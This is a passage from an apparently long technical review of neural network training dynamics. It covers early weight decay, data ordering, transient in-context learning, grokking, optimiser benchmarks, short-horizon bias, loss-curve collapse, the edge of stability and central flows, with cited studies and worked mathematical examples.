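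Arefin and colleagues also traced how the effect persists. They used the Muon optimiser, whose updates are roughly fixed in size and so change small weights by a larger fraction than large ones. In one run with 1.4 billion parameters, weight decay over the first 44 per cent of training cut the weights to 12–16 per cent of their usual size. By the end of training, the weights had recovered to only 60–66 per cent of that size, so the updates stayed larger relative to the weights long after the decay had stopped.

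To check whether these larger steps caused the gain, they trained 162-million-parameter models with the size of the weights held fixed and imposed the relative step sizes recorded in earlier runs. The steps from the run with early weight decay lowered the loss by 0.022, slightly more than the decay itself had. Using these steps only after the point where the decay had ended still lowered the loss by 0.018.

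Most of the benefit of early weight decay therefore came from its effect on later steps. This differs from a critical period, in which later training cannot make up for early training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two runs have nearly the same loss curve when they have the same ratio of learning rate to weight size. By adjusting only the learning rate, they matched the loss curve of a run without weight decay to that of a run with it, to within 0.005 on average. In these models, early weight decay seems to be mostly an indirect way of changing the learning-rate schedule, and changing the schedule directly might work as well.

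The gains are also small, about 1 per cent of the loss, and depend on the optimiser. With AdamW, early decay helped the 162-million-parameter model but not the 405-million-parameter model. Arefin and colleagues ran most of their other configurations with a single random seed.

### The order of training data in language models

Comparisons of data order often also change the amount of each kind of data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained models of 100 million to a billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of the run and mostly on English for the second. These models ended with substantially higher loss on English than models trained on English first. But the English-first models had English in both halves, so they saw about twice as much of it, which could explain their lower loss. Harwani and Zheng say that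 each half was largely long enough for convergence, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

When the data is held fixed, its order sometimes matters very little. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports final perplexities (the exponential of the loss) between 7.67 and 7.70 for three orderings of the same warm-up data, a difference in loss of 0.004. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orderings by linguistic difficulty. Models went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders, and the differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. However, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that three curricula did better than random shuffles of the same selected text.

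The clearest effect of timing comes from training on abstract synthetic data, which is unlike ordinary text. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), this training improved later question answering when it came before language pretraining, helped less in the middle of pretraining, and gave no average improvement afterwards. A low learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference, because the synthetic phase had its own optimiser and the researchers tried several rates for the late version.

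The best time to add specialised text depends on how much of it the developer adds. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied when a phase rich in code began. A mix with 80 per cent specialised data worked well when it started early, but when it started after 105 billion tokens it did much worse than a mix with 10 per cent.

The best time to introduce safety data can also depend on the test. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals at different points. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when this material arrived 20 or 60 per cent of the way through. With a search method that avoids text the model flags as harmful, they were safest when it was included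 from the start. Average scores on general benchmarks ranged only from 35.6 to 37.2 per cent. Starting later also meant less safety data in total, so the amount of data cannot explain why waiting sometimes helped.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer one reason why early data often has little effect on the final model. They tested finished models on their own training batches, in the order the models had seen them. The models did about as well on early batches as on unseen text, so they had largely forgotten the early data. With AdamW, each step shrinks the contribution of all earlier updates by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$. If $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is a tenth of the run and the learning rate is constant, an update made halfway through has less than 1 per cent of the last update's weight.

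The last updates can be less useful than earlier ones, because the learning rate may be too low by then. Bergsma and colleagues trained ten 610-million-parameter models and put the same code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70 per cent of training, the best place for this text was before the drop.

### What later training can still change

Some interventions work best late in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which made Watts and colleagues' language models forget less, favours parameters around which the loss is flat. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024), Zhou, Wang and colleagues switched image classifiers to it after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, one network trained with it for only the last one to five of 200 epochs had nearly the same test error as when trained with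 it throughout. Using it only early in training had little effect.

One example has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and the loss $\tfrac12\tanh^2(v\tanh u)$. Every point with $v=0$ is a minimum with curvature $\tanh^2 u$, so minima with smaller $|u|$ are flatter. Gradient descent stops at whichever of these points it reaches, while sharpness-aware minimisation leaves that point and moves along the line of minima to a flatter one. The early steps therefore determine the final minimum if training continues with gradient descent on the ordinary loss, but not necessarily if it switches to sharpness-aware minimisation.

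An early change can therefore persist when the training data allow several solutions and nothing later pushes the network from one to another. In Kleinman and colleagues' matrix task, extra entries provided that push. Nothing provides it in the two-pathway network, because every division between the pathways has the same loss. In Golatkar and colleagues' experiments, late weight decay did push the network, but with a small fraction of the strength it had early in training.

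Size also seems to make a network less dependent on its early training. Harwani and Zheng trained small image classifiers on random labels before a much longer phase dominated by the correct ones. Narrow networks ended with clearly lower accuracy than networks of the same width that had started on the correct labels, while in wide ones the difference almost disappeared. The wide networks reused fewer of the units that had been most active on the random labels. (A quarter of the updates in the longer phase still used random labels, so the narrow networks never trained on correct labels alone.)

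A network can retain some of what it learned early even when it appears to have lost it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. The models later relearned the first language 14 per cent faster than models that had never encountered it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had not been switched.

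## Whether findings from a short run hold in a longer one

A network can lose an ability long after acquiring it, even while its training loss keeps falling. A study that stops at step $T$ describes only the first $T$ steps. To extend its findings to later steps, researchers need a reason to think that no slower process will change the outcome.

### In-context learning that fades

In *in-context learning*, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *in-weights learning*, it stores the answers in its weights during training. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that Transformers learn in context when the training data have many rare classes and items appear in clusters. In the most favourable setting, the ability showed no sign of fading by 500,000 steps,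 when they stopped training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained in the same setting for up to 50 million steps.

Each training sequence contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and three showed another character as a distractor. The dataset had 1,600 characters with 20 images each, and every character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore predict the ninth label either by copying it from a matching image or by memorising each character's label.

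Two tests distinguished these strategies. The in-context test showed the model four images of each of two characters, with the characters randomly relabelled 0 and 1, so memorised labels were useless and guessing scored 50 per cent. The in-weights test kept the training labels but showed no other image of the character being tested, so the model could not copy the label from the context.

In a 12-layer model, accuracy on the in-context test peaked after step 500,000 and then declined until the in-context ability had disappeared. Accuracy on the in-weights test rose very slowly. The training loss kept falling and accuracy on training sequences was perfect, so neither showed the change.

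Making the model deeper did not reliably help, and in-context learning peaked lower with 18 layers than with 12. Wider models had higher peaks and slower declines. Adding more characters or more images per character raised the peak, but more characters slowed the decline while more images per character steepened it. A moderately uneven mix of common and rare characters delayed the peak considerably, but with a very uneven mix the model never learned in context.

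A moderate L2 penalty on the weights seemed to stop the decline altogether, though the model then learned little or nothing in its weights. With too strong a penalty, the decline returned. Singh and colleagues conclude that regularisation may make the ability permanent, but add "at least on the timescales that we tested". The penalised runs also ended after a finite number of steps, so, as with the original study, a longer run might give a different result.

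The experiments used two random seeds per setting. The task was artificial, and it remained so when word representations from the LLaMA language models replaced the images, which gave the same pattern. Natural language has many rare items and an uneven mix of common and rare ones, and both delay the decline in these experiments. This delay may explain why nobody had documented the effect in large language models, or the effect may not occur in them.

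### Two strategies that share a layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer model, using sequences with only two labelled images before the query. The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid. The model had memorised which label belonged to each character, but it could use this knowledge only when the correct label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

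Researchers swapped the labels of the two example images to see which strategy dominated. A model that learns in context answers with the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy answers with the label it learned in training. The model gave the swapped label earlier in training and the learned label later.

Both strategies use the second layer to find a label in the sequence and copy it to the output. In-context learning also needs the first layer to link each label to the image before it, so that the second layer can pick the label of the matching image. During the switch, the first layer stopped making this link. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, their behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from very early in training.

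The shared layer helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new model made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second-layer weights from a model that had finished ordinary training. But the strategies compete for the first layer. After a model had fully learned the hybrid strategy, in-context learning no longer emerged, even on data that normally produces it.

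A small mathematical model captures both effects. Let $\ell_C$ and $\ell_H$ be the errors of the in-context and hybrid strategies, which share some parameters, and let $a$ and $d$ be the parameters that each has to itself. The loss is

$$(\ell_C+\mu)\,\ell_H+\alpha\,\|a\|^2\|d\|^2,$$

where $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of the competition. If $\mu>0$, only a perfect hybrid can bring the loss to zero. In-context learning is faster to learn, so it appears first and then gives way. If $\mu=0$, either strategy can bring the loss to zero and the faster one stays.

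This suggested that in-context learning would persist if it were as accurate as the hybrid. In-context learning was weaker because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, so the researchers made the matching example identical to the query. In-context learning then lasted to the end of training in the small model. It also showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer model, although it had not completely faded there even with the ordinary data. A tested explanation of why in-context learning fades is better evidence about what happens later in training than a longer run alone.

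### Grokking

In other cases the useful ability appears late in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave that name to generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. They trained a small Transformer on half of the division problems modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level.

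Most of Power and colleagues' other runs stopped at 100,000 steps, when the network trained on division had barely begun to generalise. Someone who stopped there could easily have concluded that it had only memorised its training data. Power and colleagues drew much the same conclusion about networks trained on $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, which did not generalise within the allotted steps even with 95 per cent of the data. The division run shows that a network that fails to generalise in that time may still do so with more training.

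The leading explanation is that the network fits the data quickly and then weight decay slowly moves it to a better solution. Suppose that the training loss is $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$ and the loss on new data is $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12w_2^2$, because $w_2$ affects only cases missing from the training set. Training starts from $(0,10)$ with a step size of 0.1 and weight decay $\lambda=0.001$. After 100 steps the training loss is below a millionth, but the loss on new data is still 49. Weight decay shrinks $w_2$ by 0.01 per cent per step, so the loss on new data takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 0.5. Halving $\lambda$ doubles that time, and without weight decay $w_2$ stays at 10.

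In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that a large class of losses behaves this way when $\lambda$ is small. Training first approaches a set of minima almost as if there were no weight decay. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, it drifts along that set towards smaller weights. The result therefore depends on the order of the limits. In the example, letting $t$ go to infinity and then $\lambda$ to zero gives $(1,0)$, but letting $\lambda$ go to zero first gives $(1,10)$.

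The theorem describes the weights and does not by itself imply a better test loss. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) proved a related result and reproduced the delayed generalisation by simulating training with the gradients the theory predicts. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found, in 293 runs on arithmetic and similar tasks, that the delay was inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate, as in the example.

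Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' division run did not use any. Boursier and colleagues note that in classification the optimiser's own bias can have a similar effect, as in Soudry and colleagues' slow approach to the maximum-margin classifier. Boursier and colleagues' theorem does not cover that case, since it requires the weights to stay bounded without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also presents a model in which the delay occurs without weight decay.

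A long delay can also occur outside arithmetic, and whether it does depends on how the researcher sets up training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.

### Optimisers that change places

AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models. Newer methods such as Muon and SOAP multiply the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each entry separately. Papers introducing new optimisers often report matching AdamW's loss with half the training.

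Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested claims that other optimisers are faster than AdamW. They used models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and tuned each optimiser carefully. They defined the speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimiser needs. The largest speed-up was about 1.4, in the smallest models, and it fell to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Poorly tuned baselines explained part of the gap between the claimed and measured speed-ups. In a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

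Wen and colleagues found that the best optimiser depended on the length of the run. Muon was ahead at 20 tokens per parameter, but SOAP did better in longer runs, including one with 300 million parameters and 320 tokens per parameter. During training, the loss curves of two optimisers could cross several times as the learning rate fell, so the paper recommends comparing only the final models.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found different reversals. In models with 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to about 20 tokens per parameter but lost to it in a run about three times as long. Sophia could beat AdamW over 8,000 steps but then fell well behind. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that SOAP's advantage over AdamW grew with the length of the run. They attribute much of the disagreement about matrix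 methods to differences in batch size and tuning.

Tuning may also explain some of the reversals within each study, because the best settings can change with the length of the run. Semenov and colleagues usually chose settings on shorter runs and kept them for longer ones. In their smallest models, a weight decay of 0.5 beat the usual 0.1 at every length except the longest. After they retuned the methods for 16.8 billion tokens, doubling the run did not change the ranking.

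*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also reports mixed results. Muon's speed-up over AdamW stayed between 1.4 and 1.7 across most run lengths, but a third method, ADANA, started behind Muon and caught up as the runs grew longer.

*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) tested a different type of language model. Its best Muon variant reached a loss 0.116 lower than AdamW's after a billion tokens and 0.063 lower after 2.6 billion. The gap normally narrows somewhat, because all loss curves flatten. If the speed-up had stayed constant and the data exponents fitted to Chinchilla applied, the gap would have shrunk by roughly a quarter. It shrank by almost half, which suggests that the speed-up fell too, though those exponents may not suit this type of model.

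The ranking can also depend on whether the optimisers are given equal data or equal running time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on small language and image models, and Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data. With equal running time, AdamW did better on the language models, because the standard version of Muon spent over half the training time on its own calculations. AdamW's performance also suffered less when the researchers picked its settings at random.

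### Short-horizon bias

Tuning on short runs can bias the choice of step size in a predictable direction. An example is a quadratic with a noisy axis of curvature 1 and a noiseless axis of curvature 0.01. The run starts at the minimum along the noisy axis and 10 units from it along the noiseless one. On the noisy axis, each step moves toward a random target with mean zero and variance 1. The table gives the expected excess loss for a small step size, a large one, and a large one cut to 0.1 for the last 20 steps.

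| Step size | Step 20 | Step 500 | Step 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1 throughout | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, then 0.1 after step 500 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The large step size makes good progress along the flat axis, but jitter on the noisy axis hides that progress until the step size falls. Anyone who compared the losses at step 20, or even at step 500, would choose the small step size and end up with about six times the excess loss.

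Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this effect *short-horizon bias* in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. On a noisy quadratic with 1,000 dimensions, the expected loss after 250 steps was 63.86 with a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead, 42.19 with the best fixed settings, and 4.25 with a schedule tuned for the whole run.

They also tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network on MNIST. After 20,000 steps, the network using the schedule tuned for the first 100 steps had a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the network using the schedule tuned for all 20,000. The difference in classification error was smaller, but the network with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

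On quadratics, Wu and colleagues found that the bias requires both noise and unequal curvatures. If either is missing, choosing the best settings one step at a time is also best in the long run. This result assumes the settings can change at every step. With a single fixed step size and no momentum, a short run can favour the smaller step even without noise, as in the three-axis example at the start.

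The bias is probably much weaker when the trial runs are fairly long and include their own learning-rate decay. Semenov and colleagues found that, for most optimisers, the best learning rate for runs of 16,000 steps was still a good choice for runs eight times as long.

### Loss curves that collapse onto one another

There is also good evidence that researchers can predict the rest of a loss curve. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained Transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on image data and chess games. They gave each model a run length $T$ close to the best use of its compute, then rescaled its loss curve as

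$$\ell(x)=\frac{L(xT)-L_0}{L(T)-L_0},$$

where $x$ is the fraction of the run completed and $L_0$ is the estimated unavoidable loss. The curves for all sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another. With a falling learning rate, the differences between sizes over much of the run were smaller than the ordinary variation between random seeds.

At a constant learning rate, the collapse follows from the usual scaling laws. In suitable units, let the loss of a model with $p$ parameters after $t$ tokens be $L_0+t^{-\mu}+p^{-\nu}$. The best use of compute requires $\mu T^{-\mu}=\nu p^{-\nu}$, the same balance that gave Kaplan and colleagues their 10 per cent rule. Substituting this into the formula for $\ell$ gives

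$$\ell(x)=\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1},\qquad r=\frac{\nu}{\mu},$$

which does not depend on the size of the model. If both exponents are 0.35, for example, every model's avoidable loss halfway through the run is about 14 per cent above its final value.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The pattern appeared only when the models had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same value of $1/(\eta\lambda T)$, the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its updates. *Abra* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that generate images.

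Bergsma and colleagues used the collapse to choose the weight decay for large models from partial runs. They estimated each large run's final loss by matching its start to a complete curve predicted from small models. They found an almost optimal setting this way after 30 per cent of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10 per cent for one with 3.3 billion. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss so far failed for the 1.7-billion model, because the curves later crossed.

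These predictions rely on small runs already trained to the end of an equivalent schedule. They apply to the rest of a planned run, but not to training that continues past its planned end. They also don't always hold for both training and test loss. In Bergsma and colleagues' longest runs, the training loss of the larger models eventually fell below the common curve, while the loss on held-out text stayed close to the prediction.

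### Predicting loss and predicting behaviour

An accurate forecast of the loss would not have shown that Singh and colleagues' models would stop learning in context, because the models could answer training sequences correctly with or without in-context learning.

Loss and performance on practical tasks often improve together. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, closely followed validation loss in models with up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, however, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did no better across ten tests, averaging 66.98 per cent to AdamW's 67.15 per cent.

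To learn whether an ability lasts, researchers have to test it repeatedly during the run, and their choice of tests affects what they find. In the two-layer model from 2025, accuracy on the pure in-weights test barely rose above chance. If Singh and colleagues had used only that test and the in-context one, they would have seen the in-context ability disappear without finding the hybrid strategy that replaced it.

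## Whether neural network training has a limit

If a training run approached a limit, a long enough run would show which of its properties last. It is unclear whether neural network training approaches a limit, partly because people use "convergence" for several different things. The loss may approach a fixed value, the weights may approach a point, or the gradient may approach zero. The weights may also keep moving forever while the share of time they spend in each region stabilises. On a quadratic with a small enough step size and no noise, all of these happen together, but in neural network training some can happen without the others.

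### Oscillation around a minimum

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, illustrate the difference with gradient descent on

$$f(\theta_1,\theta_2)=100\sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2.$$

The curvature of this function never exceeds 100. A standard theorem therefore guarantees that gradient descent settles at a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero, if the step size is below $2/100=0.02$.

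The function has a minimum of −100 at $(-\pi/2,\pi/2)$. The coordinates $u=\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $v=\theta_1-\theta_2+\pi$ are both zero there. In these coordinates the function is $-50(\cos u+\cos v)$, and gradient descent updates each one separately by the same rule:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-100\,\eta\sin x_t.$$

With $\eta=0.01$, a coordinate that starts at 1 moves to 0.16, then to 0.0007, then to less than a billionth. With $\eta=0.04$, each step close to the minimum multiplies $x$ by about −3, so the iterates cannot stay there. They remain between −2.56 and 2.56 because the sine never exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues ran this case for 2,000 steps. The iterates, the loss and the length of the gradient (its *norm*) were still oscillating at the end, but the running averages of the loss and the gradient norm had settled.

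A step size of 0.03 produces a simpler pattern. Nearly every run that starts near the minimum ends up alternating between 1.496 and −1.496 in both coordinates. The loss converges to −7.5, far above −100, and the gradient norm stays at 99.7. The weights do not converge, but they spend half their steps at each of two points. Another step of the method leaves this distribution unchanged, which makes it an *invariant measure*.

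### Gradients that do not vanish

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used a standard 90-epoch schedule, dividing the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch stage, the loss levelled off while the gradient norm stayed roughly the same. Small samples of images exaggerate this norm, so they estimated it from 160,000 images, beyond which larger samples made little difference.

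Constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 did not bring the gradient to zero either. Because some of the loss curves still seemed to be falling after 90 epochs, the researchers extended the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs. They saw no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm did not go to zero. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103, behaved the same way.

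On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient norm did reach zero. A network can fit nearly every image in that smaller dataset, and an example it classifies correctly with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The ImageNet and WikiText models did not fit all their training data, so the gradients from different examples continued to move the weights in different directions.

As in Bertsekas's example, this kind of noise prevents convergence to a point when the step size is constant. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives a short proof for one axis of curvature $\lambda$ with normally distributed gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The iterates approach a normal distribution centred on the minimum, with variance

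$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}.$$

If $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the typical size of the true gradient is 0.23 for $\eta=0.1$ and 0.07 for $\eta=0.01$. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) analyses flatter minima, where the distribution need not be normal. When the loss grows like $x^4$, the width of the distribution shrinks like $\eta^{1/4}$ instead of $\eta^{1/2}$, so a step size 10,000 times smaller makes it only 10 times narrower.

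Noise on a fixed quadratic does not fully explain the ImageNet runs. The formula implies that smaller learning rates give smaller gradient norms, but in these runs they gave larger ones. The noise and the curvature were also larger, so the step size must have affected which part of the loss surface the network reached.

### What a level loss implies

Zhang and colleagues prove that the mean change in training loss per step, taken over $n$ steps, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem covers networks trained with weight decay from small enough starting weights, and it does not require the network to fit its data or the curvature to be bounded. Without random batches, the result would follow almost immediately because the weights stay bounded. The changes in loss would add up to the difference between the last loss and the first, which is bounded, so dividing it by $n$ gives a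 mean that tends to zero.

The theorem does not imply that the loss is low. Its conclusion also holds for the oscillation at −7.5, where the loss does not change. It also does not imply that the loss has a limit. For example, a loss of $2+\sin(\ln t)$ changes less and less per step but keeps swinging between 1 and 3, and its running average keeps swinging between about 1.3 and 2.7. Zhang and colleagues cite an example by Jean-Christophe Yoccoz of a continuous rule on a bounded set whose time averages never converge. They leave open whether gradient descent can behave this way.

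A level loss does constrain the curvature. Let $g$ be the gradient that the method uses at a step and $h$ the curvature along that step. To second order, a step lowers the expected loss by $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$ because it goes downhill and raises it by $\tfrac12\eta^2h\|g\|^2$ because the surface curves upwards. If the loss no longer changes on average, the two effects must balance:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla L\|^2=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[h\,\|g\|^2\big].$$

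When each step uses all the data, $g$ is the true gradient. Unless this gradient is zero, the curvature along the steps must then average $2/\eta$, with more weight on steps where the gradient is large. Zhang and colleagues derive a rougher version of this balance and describe their argument as heuristic.

### The edge of stability

The value $2/\eta$ also appears in runs whose loss is still falling. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks using all the data at every step and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. They trained one small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, so $2/\eta=200$.

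The sharpness rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and after about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. On a quadratic, the swings would have kept growing. Here, the sharpness stayed close to 200 and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the *edge of stability*, and found it in many architectures and tasks. When they cut the step size from $2/200$ to $2/300$ partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new edge at 300.

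A small enough step size avoids the edge of stability, but training then takes much longer. In a simulation of training with infinitely small steps, the sharpness of one standard image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the edge throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

The weights can still converge to a point when training reaches the edge of stability. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) construct a simple function on which the oscillation eventually dies out, and prove that the final sharpness is just below $2/\eta$. Training at the edge of stability therefore does not determine whether the weights converge.

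With random batches, the sharpness does not always settle, and the step size alone does not determine its value, though larger steps and smaller batches generally lead to flatter regions. Even without random batches, the largest curvature can differ somewhat from $2/\eta$. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports several curvatures 5 to 14 per cent above $2/\eta$ in a small Transformer, although the curvature along the actual step equalled $2/\eta$.

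### Central flows

The swings along the steepest direction are hard to predict one by one, but their average effect is simpler. Suppose that the weights are at distance $x$ from their average position $w$ along the steepest direction $\mathbf{u}$, and let $S$ be the sharpness at $w$. The gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L(w)+x\,S\,\mathbf{u}+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(w).$$

As $x$ alternates in sign, the middle term averages out. The last term does not, because $x^2$ is never negative, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore model the averaged path by the equation

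$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\Big],$$

which they call a *central flow*. Below the edge of stability $\sigma^2$ is zero. At the edge, it takes whatever value keeps the sharpness from rising above $2/\eta$. If several curvatures reach the edge, a matrix takes the place of $\sigma^2$.

A two-parameter loss, $\tfrac12yx^2-0.005y$, shows how this works. Here $y$ is the curvature along $x$. With a step size of 0.1, $y$ rises by about 0.0005 per step when $x$ is close to zero, and once $y$ passes 20, the swings in $x$ grow. Each step also lowers $y$ by $0.05x^2$, so $y$ falls overall whenever $x^2$ exceeds 0.01. It can stay near 20 only if $x^2$ averages 0.01, which is the value of $\sigma^2$ in the central flow.

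Cohen and colleagues derived their equations informally and tested them on six architectures, including convolutional networks, Transformers and a Mamba sequence model. The weights generally stayed close to the central flow throughout training and were much further from the path of infinitely small steps. The flow also accurately predicted the size of the swings and the smoothed training loss. The networks and datasets were small because computing a central flow takes a lot of processing. The predictions were less accurate at large learning rates, after large spikes and in networks with non-smooth components such as the common ReLU activation.

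Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss along the central flow never rises, so the measured loss can rise temporarily while the loss along the flow keeps falling. Since the usual training losses cannot fall below zero, the loss along the flow must approach a limit, even if the weights do not. That limit could still be well above the lowest achievable loss.

Central flows originally covered only gradient descent and two adaptive methods without momentum. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived versions for heavy ball, Adam and AdamW, and found in experiments that these flows follow the real optimisers through the transition to the edge of stability. Other models keep more detail. *Rod Flow* (2026) tracks the midpoint of two successive iterates and the gap between them. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the swings,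 and so reproduces the sharpness overshooting $2/\eta$ before it settles, which a central flow leaves out.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, models the loss as the sum of a steep valley and a slope of relative size $\epsilon$ along its floor. Berthier obtains the central flow as the limit when $\epsilon$ tends to zero, not when the number of steps tends to infinity. For small $\epsilon$, the swings change sign at every step, the sharpness fluctuates over about $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ steps, and the weights travel along the valley over about $1/\epsilon$ steps. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the last two timescales are about 100 and 10,000 steps. Berthier presents the result as a well-supported conjecture and notes that artificial examples can break one of its assumptions.

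*Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) extends the approach to random batches. Its equations describe the mean and spread of the weights over many runs, and reduce to the central flow when every batch contains all the data. Differences in curvature between batches lower the sharpness at which training becomes unstable. In tests on a deep linear network and a small network for handwritten digits, the equations were more accurate than a model with infinitely small steps, but they failed when the weights were far from normally distributed.

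### A distribution in place of a point

One response to these results is to stop using limits to describe neural network training. Cohen and colleagues take roughly this position, since they set aside rates of convergence and aim to describe local behaviour throughout a run. An invariant measure also requires a fixed update rule, but Farid points out that the learning rate and the stream of data usually change during training.

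Another response is to keep the limit but apply it to the distribution of the weights. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, study how well a network performs on new data when its weights never converge. Earlier theory compared the final losses of networks trained on two datasets that differ in one example. If these losses are always close, the network cannot depend too heavily on any single example, which limits the gap between training and test loss. Chandramoorthy and colleagues replace the final loss with its average over an endless run and prove a similar bound.

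They trained four copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different starting points. The weights followed very different paths, but the running averages of test accuracy converged to similar values. Their theory assumes that these averages agree for almost every starting point. The critical-period experiments are a possible counterexample, because weights trained on blurred images are another starting point for training on sharp ones. After 160 epochs on sharp images, those networks still had a higher error than networks that had never seen blurred ones. Either the assumption fails for them or the averages take much longer to agree.

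*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with a constant step size $\eta$ and noise that never vanishes, the long-run time spent near each group of stationary points is roughly proportional to $e^{-E/\eta}$. The "energy" $E$ depends on both the loss and the noise, so the group with the lowest energy may not have the lowest loss. The step size acts like a temperature. If two groups differ in energy by 0.01, the iterates spend about 150 times as long near the lower-energy group when $\eta=0.002$, and about 22,000 times as long when $\eta=0.001$.

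Reaching this distribution may take far longer than any real run. Azizian and colleagues note that the usual continuous-time approximation of stochastic gradient descent takes exponentially longer to approach its own long-run distribution as the step size shrinks. A run could therefore stay near one group of stationary points for its whole length.

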